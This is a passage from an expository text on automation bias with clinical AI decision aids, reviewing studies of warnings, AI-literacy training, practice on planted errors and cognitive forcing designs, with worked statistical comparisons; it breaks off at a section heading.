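The doctor could spot an old pulse reading and an unsuitable patient, but several kinds of error can't be detected from a single case. A hospital can find them only by comparing the aid's output with what happened to many patients.

| Error | What one clinician can do | What an audit can compare |
|---|---|---|
| **Old or missing input** | Measure it again | How often inputs are old or missing |
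| **Patient outside the intended use** | Check the instructions | How many such patients the aid assesses |
| **Invented fact in a summary** | Check it against the record | Errors per 100 summaries |
| **Probabilities too high or too low** | Very little | Predicted and actual rates of disease |
| **Lower sensitivity in one group** | Very little | Sensitivity in each group |
| **Label that does not match need** | Ask how the developers defined it | The score and a direct measure of need |
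| **Gradual decline in performance** | Very little | Results from month to month |

Poor calibration is as hard for one doctor to notice as low sensitivity in a small group of patients. Suppose an aid gives patients a 10% risk when their true risk is 20%. If a doctor sees 20 of these patients a year, the aid predicts that two will be ill, and in 21% of years she will find two or fewer. A hospital that pools 1,000 such patients will find about 200 cases instead of the predicted 100.

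Clinicians' notes of disagreement are useful for an audit, but they leave out the cases in which automation bias did harm, because a clinician who accepts wrong advice has no disagreement to record. An auditor also needs a random sample of cases where clinicians accepted the advice, and a way to establish the right answer without the model.

Finding missed patients this way takes a lot of work. At 2% prevalence, only 2 of the 884 unflagged patients in the earlier table were ill, so an auditor would have to investigate an average of 442 to find one. Searching later records for new diagnoses takes less work, but it misses patients who went to another hospital or were never diagnosed.

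Abdelqader and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor how many alerts staff receive, how often they override them, how long they take to act, and what happens to patients. They report that most tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that funding for this work is rare.

Comparing groups raises a legal problem, because a hospital may need sensitive data such as patients' ethnicity. The European Union's Omnibus now allows hospitals, as an exception, to process such data to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must show that other data would not be enough, protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The provision does not require them to look for bias.

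## Warnings and AI-literacy courses

Once a hospital knows from an audit how often an aid is wrong, the cheapest response is to tell its staff. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether such a message changes people's decisions, using the tissue-sample task in which volunteers had picked up an aid's bias and kept it after the aid was removed.

### Three experiments with a warning

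As before, participants classified 60 samples with the aid and then 25 without it. The aid mislabelled all ten samples that had one particular mixture of colours (40% dark cells in Experiment 1, 60% in the others). Participants were not recruited as clinicians.

In Experiment 1, 175 university students read a short description of the AI. One group also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third saw no figure. Vicente and Matute had rounded the true error rate of 16.7% to 20%. They expected people told that 20% were wrong to be more careful, because wording can change how people judge identical facts. Physicians, for example, choose surgery more often when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate.

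Experiments 2 and 3 used online volunteers and replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make mistakes. The unwarned groups read only that such systems can help reduce human error. Experiment 3 also had a group that read the warning but worked without the aid. The table shows how often each group misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

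| | People | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase (no aid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: "20% wrong"** | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| **Experiment 1: "80% correct"** | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| **Experiment 1: no figure** | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2: warned** | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| **Experiment 2: not warned** | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3: warned, with aid** | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| **Experiment 3: not warned, with aid** | 84 | 35% | 24% |
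| **Experiment 3: warned, no aid** | 78 | 4% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's Experiment 1, the group told that an aid was "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure, though only in the second half of the aided phase (P = 0.022). The "80% correct" group did not. But the two groups given a figure did not differ significantly from each other (P = 0.997), so the results don't show, as Vicente and Matute conclude, that stressing an aid's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, also found no difference between the two wordings. In them, people were less likely to accept an AI's advice after reading any figure about its performance than after reading none.

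The effect in Experiment 1 was small. The message people read accounted for about 4% of the variation in error rates not explained by other factors (partial η² = 0.043). The effect on errors in the aided phase was no longer significant in an analysis that also allowed for whether dark or light cells meant disease (P = 0.068).

Students also estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%, while those who had seen no figure came closest to the truth, with an average guess of 22%. Yet the students who had seen no figure followed the AI's mistakes most often, so knowing roughly how often an aid fails evidently does not ensure that people recognise a failure.

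Experiment 2 has the clearest result in favour of warnings. The warned group made significantly fewer errors across the two phases (P = 0.005), although the effect was again small (partial η² = 0.039). Warned participants were also more likely to report noticing the AI make mistakes (93% compared with 82%).

In Experiment 3, the same warning made almost no difference while the aid was on. Unwarned participants with the aid made 31 percentage points more errors than people without it, and the warning reduced that gap by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. After the aid was switched off, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never had it. The warned group also made more errors than those people (15% compared with 6%), but not significantly more. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning gave some protection. As in Experiment 1,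 this inference is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other after the aid was switched off.

Combining the two experiments somewhat strengthens the case for the warning. They used the same task and warning, so their published averages can be pooled, with more weight on the more precise result. On this rough calculation, the warning lowered errors by about 9 points while the aid was on (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) and about 12 points afterwards (5 to 18). The warning probably works, but it leaves much of the harm in place. It may help more after the aid is off because warned people still take the label as the quickest answer while it is on the screen, but are less inclined to learn from it what a diseased sample looks like, though nobody has tested this explanation.

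The warning also did not clearly stop people from extending the AI's bias to new cases. In Experiment 2, warned participants classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's bias 59% of the time, compared with 66% for unwarned participants, but the difference was not significant.

Experiments 2 and 3 also compared an AI that wrongly reported disease with one that wrongly reported its absence. People made slightly more errors with the false alarms, but the difference was not significant, and automation bias has been reported to be strongest when a machine labels a case normal. The volunteers were also judging an invented disease, so they may not have weighed a missed diagnosis as a doctor would.

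Other researchers have had less success with warnings. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Vered and colleagues in which participants read that the AI's advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it, but still followed its wrong advice. A warning is unusually likely to help in the tissue task, because anyone who looks carefully can see the right answer. A warned doctor who distrusts a sepsis score may have no quick way to check it.

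### Physicians who had taken a course

A course can explain why a model makes mistakes and how to look for them, which a one-sentence warning on a screen can't. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026 and as a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

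The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. For 22 of the physicians, ChatGPT's recommendations were unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

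Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| **First-choice diagnosis correct** | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

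These averages cover all six cases, but the second group had faulty advice on only half of them. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, the whole loss fell on the three faulty ones. It would then be about 28 points per faulty case in the reasoning score and 37 in the first-choice diagnosis. The loss would be larger still among physicians who read the advice, since those who never opened it could not be misled by it. (Some of the loss may have fallen on the unaltered cases instead, if physicians who spotted a planted error stopped using ChatGPT's good advice as well.)

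The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so, as in the mammogram experiment, the loss compared with working alone was probably smaller.

The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training remain susceptible to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every physician in it had taken the course. Wrong advice might have affected untrained physicians twice as much, or exactly as much. The result is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training cannot prevent automation bias, but a course could still reduce the bias a lot.

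No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to AI training or no training and then measured how often they accepted wrong advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 licensed physicians, all of them trained in AI, and a later trial of nudges also recruited only trained physicians. Hospitals that buy AI training courses to prevent over-reliance therefore lack direct evidence that the courses work.

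A suitable trial would not be especially hard to design. Half of the clinicians could take the course before the test and the other half after it, so nobody would miss out. But the trial would have to be much larger than Qazi and colleagues' trial. Suppose untrained clinicians accept 50% of wrong recommendations, as Choudhury and colleagues' nurses and physicians did, and a course cuts this to 40%. Researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula. If each clinician judged six wrong recommendations, each group would need at least 65 clinicians, and perhaps twice as many, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

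### An exercise for medical students

Medical schools have begun to teach the subject before students treat patients. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a diagnostic case on a web application. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

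Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after consulting the chatbot, 26 became less accurate, and 94 did not change. Students who had done worst at the start gained the most. Part of this is expected, because a student with a perfect first ranking can't improve, and some of those with a poor one would have done better on a second look without help.

Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. That may be true, but the rating is a poor test of it. If a student dropped the right diagnosis because of the chatbot and then reported that it had influenced her, her rating was accurate. To test whether she could tell the difference, the researchers needed to ask whether she thought the change was an improvement.

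Like the physicians in Pakistan, all of these students were taught first, so the exercise doesn't show what effect the lecture had. It is probably more useful as a teaching tool. About one student in seven finished the case with a worse answer than they started with, and a teacher can go through with them how that happened. Hayden and colleagues recommend this kind of debriefing, together with basic coursework on AI and practice on cases.

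### When the wrong advice comes from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague has the same effect as wrong information from AI, and argue that the aim should be calibrated reliance. If they are right, a course that teaches doctors to be wary of AI in particular has the wrong aim.

Qazi and colleagues' trial can't resolve the objection, because nobody in it received the same faulty recommendations from a human. Experiments that vary the label on identical advice have conflicting results. In Glickman and Sharot's face-judging task, participants deferred to the same model about twice as often when they believed it was an AI, but the participants were not clinicians.

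In a chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Choudhury and colleagues note that substantial subgroups of both radiologists and less specialised physicians followed it repeatedly. All of the advice came from human experts, though some was labelled as AI advice, and the wrong advice did harm under either label. This supports the objection. A confident wrong diagnosis may mislead a doctor reading one case, whoever appears to have written it.

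Even if a wrong answer is equally persuasive from a model or a colleague, the model's may do more harm to a hospital's patients. Two colleagues seldom share all the same blind spots, so one may catch the other's mistake. A model gives much the same advice to every doctor who consults it, so if it handles one group of patients badly, it will do so on every ward. Doctors also learn over the years which colleagues to believe about what, and they can ask a colleague to explain.

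Calibrated reliance is harder to dispute as the goal of training, which should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. A course that only made doctors more suspicious would lead them to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

Both errors probably occurred in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The group given error-free recommendations still chose the wrong first diagnosis 9.5% of the time. Some of these physicians may never have opened the recommendation, and others may have read it and preferred their own answer. A course tested only on planted errors could look successful because it had taught people to ignore the aid.

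### What general suspicion costs

Let *a* be the share of cases in which an aid is right. Suppose a warning raises a clinician's accuracy by *x* points when the aid is wrong and lowers it by *y* points when the aid is right. The warning does more good than harm if

(1 − *a*)*x* > *ay*.

Take the 9 points by which the general warning reduced errors in Vicente and Matute's pooled results. If an aid is right 90% of the time, the warning is worth giving only if it costs less than 1 point of accuracy on the cases the aid gets right. If the aid is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 4 points. (This counts every mistake as equally serious.)

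Vicente and Matute found no sign that their messages made people worse at classifying the samples the AI labelled correctly. But their participants could classify nearly all of those samples without help, so they would usually have been right even if they ignored the AI. In a difficult diagnosis, a doctor who rejects correct advice has to rely on her own judgement, which may be wrong. Vicente and Matute also cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

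Distrusting models does more harm as they improve. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians worked from the text of the health record at three stages of each patient's care. Two other physicians scored the diagnoses and could seldom tell which came from a model. The table shows how many patients received the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

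| | Triage | Seen by emergency physician | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o1** | 51 (67%) | 55 (72%) | 62 (82%) |
| **Physician 1** | 42 (55%) | 47 (62%) | 60 (79%) |
| **Physician 2** | 38 (50%) | 40 (53%) | 53 (70%) |

If Physician 1 had ignored the model's opinion at triage on principle, she would have diagnosed 42 of the 76 patients correctly, compared with 51 if she had always copied it. Copying would still have meant 25 wrong diagnoses. If the two made their mistakes independently, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right about 65 patients. The true figure is probably lower, since some cases are hard for everyone, but the gap between 51 and 65 gives an idea of what calibrated reliance could add to a good model.

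Brodeur and colleagues did not show the model's opinions to the physicians, so the comparison doesn't show how those opinions would have affected them. For evidence on that, they cite two earlier trials of GPT-4, an older model. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, physicians who could consult it scored 76%, and physicians with conventional resources scored 74%. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that outscored them, and a general warning would hardly have helped them.

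The second trial, on five cases about how to manage a patient, had a different result. Physicians scored 34% without GPT-4 and 41% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%, so physicians had little to gain by trusting it more. A newer model, o1-preview, scored 89% on the same cases. A doctor who had learned from GPT-4 how far to trust an LLM would have been much too cautious with o1-preview. That model is now well out of date too, and any course that teaches a fixed level of trust will have the same problem as models change.

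The emergency-department results have important limits. A computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* noted that the model's task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point and add that emergency decisions often concern where a patient should go and what to do immediately. The model also received only text, and in a set of teaching cases it was no better than physicians at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Rodman, a senior author of the study and one of the three objectors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that good diagnostic performance "does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

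Some physicians go further than Rodman. In a perspective essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, they argue, according to Medical Economics, that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. Physicians who oversee such a system could make care worse by overruling it. If that is true of a particular tool, telling its users to be suspicious of it would harm patients. But consistently outperforming humans is a demanding condition. A model that misses a third of diagnoses at triage still leaves many for a doctor to catch, if she can tell which ones it missed.

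A more specific warning might help with that. In the tissue task, the AI's errors all came from one mixture of colours, yet the warnings applied equally to every sample. Telling people to double-check samples with nearly balanced colours would have directed them to 20 of the 60 samples, including all ten errors, and let them trust the AI on the other 40. None of the three experiments tried this. A hospital could similarly warn staff that a sepsis aid misses the disease more often in women who have recently given birth, but only if someone has checked that it does.

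## Practice on faulty outputs

Besides warning clinicians that an aid can fail, a hospital can let them experience its failures in a simulation, where no patient is at risk. The idea is that people learn more from a failure that has misled them than from one they have only heard about.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain why practice on faulty outputs might work. Each time an aid is right, its user trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Skipping a check usually does no harm, so she skips more of them. A failure makes her trust the aid less and check it more, and they expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success. A warning may do little to break the habit of skipping checks, because the user goes on seeing correct advice every day.

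### Experiments with a simulated spacecraft

The best evidence comes from psychologists in Berlin who tested engineering students, not clinicians. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. To see a tank level or flow rate, students had to click on it, and the reading then stayed visible for ten seconds. The computer logged these clicks, so the researchers could tell how thoroughly each student had checked the aid.

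Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this task with 24 participants to study false diagnoses by the aid. Some participants saw a few false diagnoses during training, while others were told only that the aid could fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants (five people) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, which is too few to show whether the training prevented errors as well as increasing checking.

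Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied missed alarms instead. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who didn't follow the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid caught all ten. The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

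At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures (8 of 10) overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them (2 of 11). The groups were tiny, but chance is an unlikely explanation for so large a difference (P < 0.01). At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned from one real failure roughly what the second had learned in training, but in a hospital that failure could have harmed a patient.

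Experience of missed alarms did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, however, both groups had been through missed alarms, two in one group and four in the other, which weakens the comparison. The first nine faults are a cleaner test because the students who had only heard about failures had not yet met any. During those faults, both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The students with experience of missed alarms did look at more readings when the aid reported no fault (19 clicks a minute compared with 14).

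So the students had learned not to rely on the aid to raise an alarm, but they still trusted its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues note that in the earlier work, people who saw false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm sounded. The researchers recommend that training include failures of every function an aid performs. For a prescribing system, that would mean missing alerts as well as false ones.

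### First and second failures

In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported a larger experiment in *Misuse of automation*, with 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. Manzey and colleagues analysed it again in their 2012 article. All the students had learned to diagnose faults by hand, passed a test and been told to always cross-check the aid. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

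| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No earlier failure** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| **One earlier failure** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier failure appears to have cut errors by about three quarters, although the result would no longer be significant if one or two students had decided differently. In the two longer sessions, students who had experienced a failure also checked more of the necessary readings when the aid was right (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the other students), and they didn't take significantly longer.

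Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid continued to be right, but they kept checking almost everything. A questionnaire about trust could therefore mislead a trainer who used it to decide when staff needed more practice.

Of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading and five had looked at all of them. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked those five what they had seen, only one could correctly report the readings that contradicted the aid. Three of the others remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In another experiment in the 2012 article, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent much longer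 on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it read everything at their usual speed.

A supervisor who watches a trainee open the right page can't tell whether she has taken in what it says. Rules that require staff to look at certain results before accepting an algorithm's advice don't ensure that they take those results in. Trainers would learn more by covering the screen and asking the trainee what the results were.

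### Whether training can work

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey write that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also worked on all the Berlin experiments, and in 2012 he and his colleagues suggested that experiencing failures directly may be an effective countermeasure.

The two statements are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". Two of the 44 students who had already experienced a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis, as did most of Bahner and colleagues' students after experiencing only missed alarms. But if the review's statement means that training makes no useful difference, the group's own results count against it. No review could establish so broad a claim, because reviews can cover only the kinds of training that people have tried.

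The evidence about instructions is more consistent. Everyone in these experiments was told that the aid could fail, and many still followed it when it did. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a much longer course in AI literacy and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. In the Berlin experiments, encountering a failure made people check that function of the aid more closely and probably made them less likely to miss the next failure of the same kind, at least for an hour or two. The Berlin experiments had few participants, none of whom were making medical decisions. As in the tissue-sample task, participants could also always find out whether the aid was right, which a doctor often can't.

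### Better judgement or more suspicion

After training, people may accept less wrong advice because they have become better at telling it from right advice, or because they accept less advice of any kind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong.

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate the two. Let *H* be the share of right advice a clinician accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice she accepts. Her ability to tell them apart is

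*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, *z* is 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%. A clinician who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a *d*′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious she is.

Suppose that before training, a clinician accepts 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. Her *d*′ is 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.4. The table compares two possible results of a course, for 100 yes-or-no decisions, 10 of which the aid gets wrong.

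| | Before training | More suspicious | Better at telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice accepted** | 95% | 80% | 93% |
| **Wrong advice accepted** | 60% | 29% | 30% |
| ***d*′** | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| **Errors from accepting wrong advice** | 6.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| **Errors from rejecting right advice** | 4.5 | 18.0 | 6.3 |
| **Total errors** | 10.5 | 20.9 | 9.3 |

Suspicion prevents 3.1 errors but causes 13.5 new ones, which doubles the clinician's total errors. Better judgement prevents 3.0 and causes 1.8. Suspicion would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice were more than 4.4 times as bad as rejecting right advice. That could be true of a rare and deadly disease, but a hospital could get the same result more easily by lowering the threshold at which its aid raises an alert.

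A final test containing only wrong advice would hide the difference, since the suspicious clinician would score 71% and the one with better judgement 70%. The test should therefore also include right advice, preferably some that looks wrong at first.

The gain also depends on how often the aid is wrong. The suspicious clinician makes fewer errors than before training only if more than a third of the advice is wrong. Even the clinician with better judgement makes slightly more errors than before if less than about 6% is wrong, because she has also become a little more cautious. She could avoid this by accepting 95% of right advice, as she did before training. With a *d*′ of 2.0, she would then accept only 36% of wrong advice, and so make fewer errors than before with any aid that is sometimes wrong.

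Two of the clinical experiments described earlier give an idea of where clinicians start. Choudhury and colleagues' nurses and physicians accepted 84% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, a *d*′ of about 1.0. In the eardrum study, participants who disagreed with the aid switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so their *d*′ in those cases was close to 0. (Both figures are rough, partly because they pool the decisions of many people.)

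The Berlin error rates cover only cases where the aid failed, so they can't show by themselves whether students were using better judgement or were just more suspicious of the aid. But students who had seen the aid fail looked at more of the readings that could show whether it was right, which is a better sign of judgement than rejecting more diagnoses would have been.

### A session for clinicians

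*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review by Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians assess the patient independently first, look for findings that contradict the advice, and take diagnostic time-outs. The review does not test these proposals. The session below combines them with the experiments' findings, using a hospital's sepsis aid as the example.

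For each patient, the doctor reads the record and writes down her own estimate of the risk before seeing the aid's. The main benefit is that the trainer can then see whether the advice changed a right answer or a wrong one. It's less clear that judging alone protects doctors from the aid's errors, since working unaided first did not protect Vicente and Matute's volunteers.

**Trainers can then add the advice, with several kinds of error.** Testing each kind separately follows from Bahner and colleagues' results, though they did not try it with clinical software. The table gives some examples.

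| Planted error | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed alert** | No alert for a patient with sepsis | A rising pulse and lactate |
| **False alert** | An alert for a patient whose pulse is fast because of pain | The pulse settles after pain relief |
| **Old input** | "Low risk", based on a pulse three hours old | The time beside the reading |
| **Unsuitable patient** | A score for a child from an aid for adults | The instructions for use |
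| **Invented fact** | A drug allergy in an LLM's summary | The original record has no allergy |
| **Missing fact** | A summary that leaves out an anticoagulant | The drug chart |

Each planted error needs a clue that a careful clinician could find. Otherwise trainees can learn only to distrust the aid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to check, so some clues should take effort to find. The best source of planted errors is the hospital's audit of the aid, if it has one. LLMs could help write the cases, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues argue that they make large simulations affordable. However, written cases can't teach a radiologist to notice what the software missed on a scan.

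**Practice cases need a defensible answer.** This is harder to find in treatment than in diagnosis. There is no agreed best treatment for the low blood pressure of sepsis, for example, so *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* measured whether clinicians could spot unsafe recommendations. It used a realistic physical simulation and tracked clinicians' eye movements. A trainer could do the same by planting a dose that no specialist would defend. Eye-tracking could also show whether trainees look at the contradictory evidence, although the Berlin students show that looking at it isn't enough.

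Training can include an explanation of the answer after each case. The evidence for this kind of feedback is promising but mixed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on an LLM's advice to fit its accuracy within a few rounds. A second experiment tested the prediction that the model's accuracy would affect reliance less without feedback. But participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite getting feedback after every case.

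The two results may differ because people can learn how far to trust an aid in general without learning to tell which of its answers are wrong. Besides saying that the aid was wrong, a trainer should therefore ask what the doctor saw, point out the clue to the error, and explain what the doctor would have seen if the aid had been right. This feedback is only a proposal, but it fits the finding that some people look at the evidence without taking it in.

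Practice without feedback could do harm. A trainee who never learns which outputs contained planted errors might pick up a bias from them, as Vicente and Matute's volunteers did from their aid.

The second set of cases should use new patients, because doctors could do well on the same ones by remembering the answers. It should include the same kinds of error in different forms, along with plenty of correct advice, so that the trainer can compare how often doctors accept wrong and correct advice with the rates in the first set. A group that repeats the session without planted errors would show how much of the improvement comes from ordinary practice.

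The results will be a more reliable measure of a department than of any one doctor. Suppose each set contains 10 wrong recommendations, and a doctor passes if she accepts no more than four. A doctor who still accepts 60% of wrong advice would pass by luck 17% of the time, while one who has learned to accept only 30% would fail 15% of the time.

### How many errors to plant

If an aid is wrong for 2% of patients, a 40-case training session with the same error rate would contain no errors 45% of the time. Trainers therefore have to raise that rate, as researchers do in their experiments.

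If the aid fails often during practice, trainees may learn to expect that failure rate as well as to recognize the clues to an error. Someone who has just seen an aid fail in half of her cases has good reason to be suspicious of it, but the same suspicion would be harmful on a ward where the aid fails in 2% of cases. With the figures in the signal detection example, it would prevent 0.6 errors per 100 patients and cause 14.7.

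The 2012 results suggest that trainers may not need many errors. After a single wrong diagnosis, participants checked more thoroughly for the rest of a two-hour session. If clinicians respond the same way, it would make sense to plant one or two errors of each kind and fill the rest of the session with correct advice. Twelve errors in 60 cases, a rate of 20%, would cover each of the six kinds in the table twice.

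Trainers could also end by telling doctors how often the real aid is wrong and for which patients, then giving them a block of cases with an error rate close to that. Doctors would practise accepting good advice again before they went back to work. None of the studies described here appears to have tested this, and the earlier results on warnings suggest that telling doctors the true rate may not be enough.

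It is also unclear when in training the first error should appear. A trainer could begin with correct advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, so that the first failure comes as a surprise. In the experiment with 88 students, however, a failure at the start was enough to change how they checked.

### How long the effect lasts

The longest gap between the two failures in that experiment was 20 correct diagnoses, or about two hours. A busy doctor could see that many outputs in one shift.

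Checking remained more thorough throughout those two hours, which Manzey and colleagues take as a sign that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. After 5 correct diagnoses, the group that had experienced an earlier failure made no errors, while the group that had not made six. In the second pair of groups, tested after 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were two and three. The benefit may have faded, or the smaller difference may be due to chance, but five errors are too few to tell. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which take months or years to develop at work had to appear within hours in their laboratory.

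A hospital that wants to know how often to repeat the training will have to measure how long its effect lasts. It could test one group of clinicians a week after the session, another after three months and another after a year, using new cases and counting both kinds of error. Each clinician should be tested only once, because a test with planted errors is also practice.

Trainees may be the best people to start with because, as Bjelogrlic and colleagues point out, they are still forming their habits of reliance. But they will use many different aids over their careers. The Berlin students didn't carry what they had learned from one function of an aid over to another, so a doctor who has practised on a sepsis score may be no better prepared for an LLM's summary. Even an update to an aid could change which patients it gets wrong, and the hospital would then need new practice cases.

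## Changes to how and when advice is shown

Trainers have to teach every new member of staff and repeat the practice for every new aid. A change to the software or the workflow reaches everyone who uses the aid, including people who missed the training. It also works at the moment of decision, when a tired doctor may not remember what she learned. But a design that makes clinicians slower to accept wrong advice may also make them slower to accept advice that would correct their own mistakes.

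### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they settle on an answer. Medicine used such steps long before AI, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the requirement that doctors explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to decision aids. Their 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians. They looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

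Some participants saw the suggestion and a short explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked out the right ingredient. It combines the three forcing designs because their results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
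|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Meals with wrong advice** | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With forcing, people followed 48% of wrong suggestions, down from 64% without it. This recovered a little under half of the accuracy they lost when the advice was wrong, so they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI.

Accuracy on all meals hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people less accurate when the advice was right. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy with right advice fell from about 72% to 67% (a rough calculation from rounded figures). With an aid that is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the same effects would probably lower accuracy overall.

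Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the average differences were small. People found the forcing designs more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the full task of choosing both ingredients from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but others showed no significant gain. Forcing may therefore help least with the staff who most need it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and make performance worse.

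The button has a further drawback in medicine. A doctor who is confident and wrong has no reason to click it.

### AI as first or second opinion

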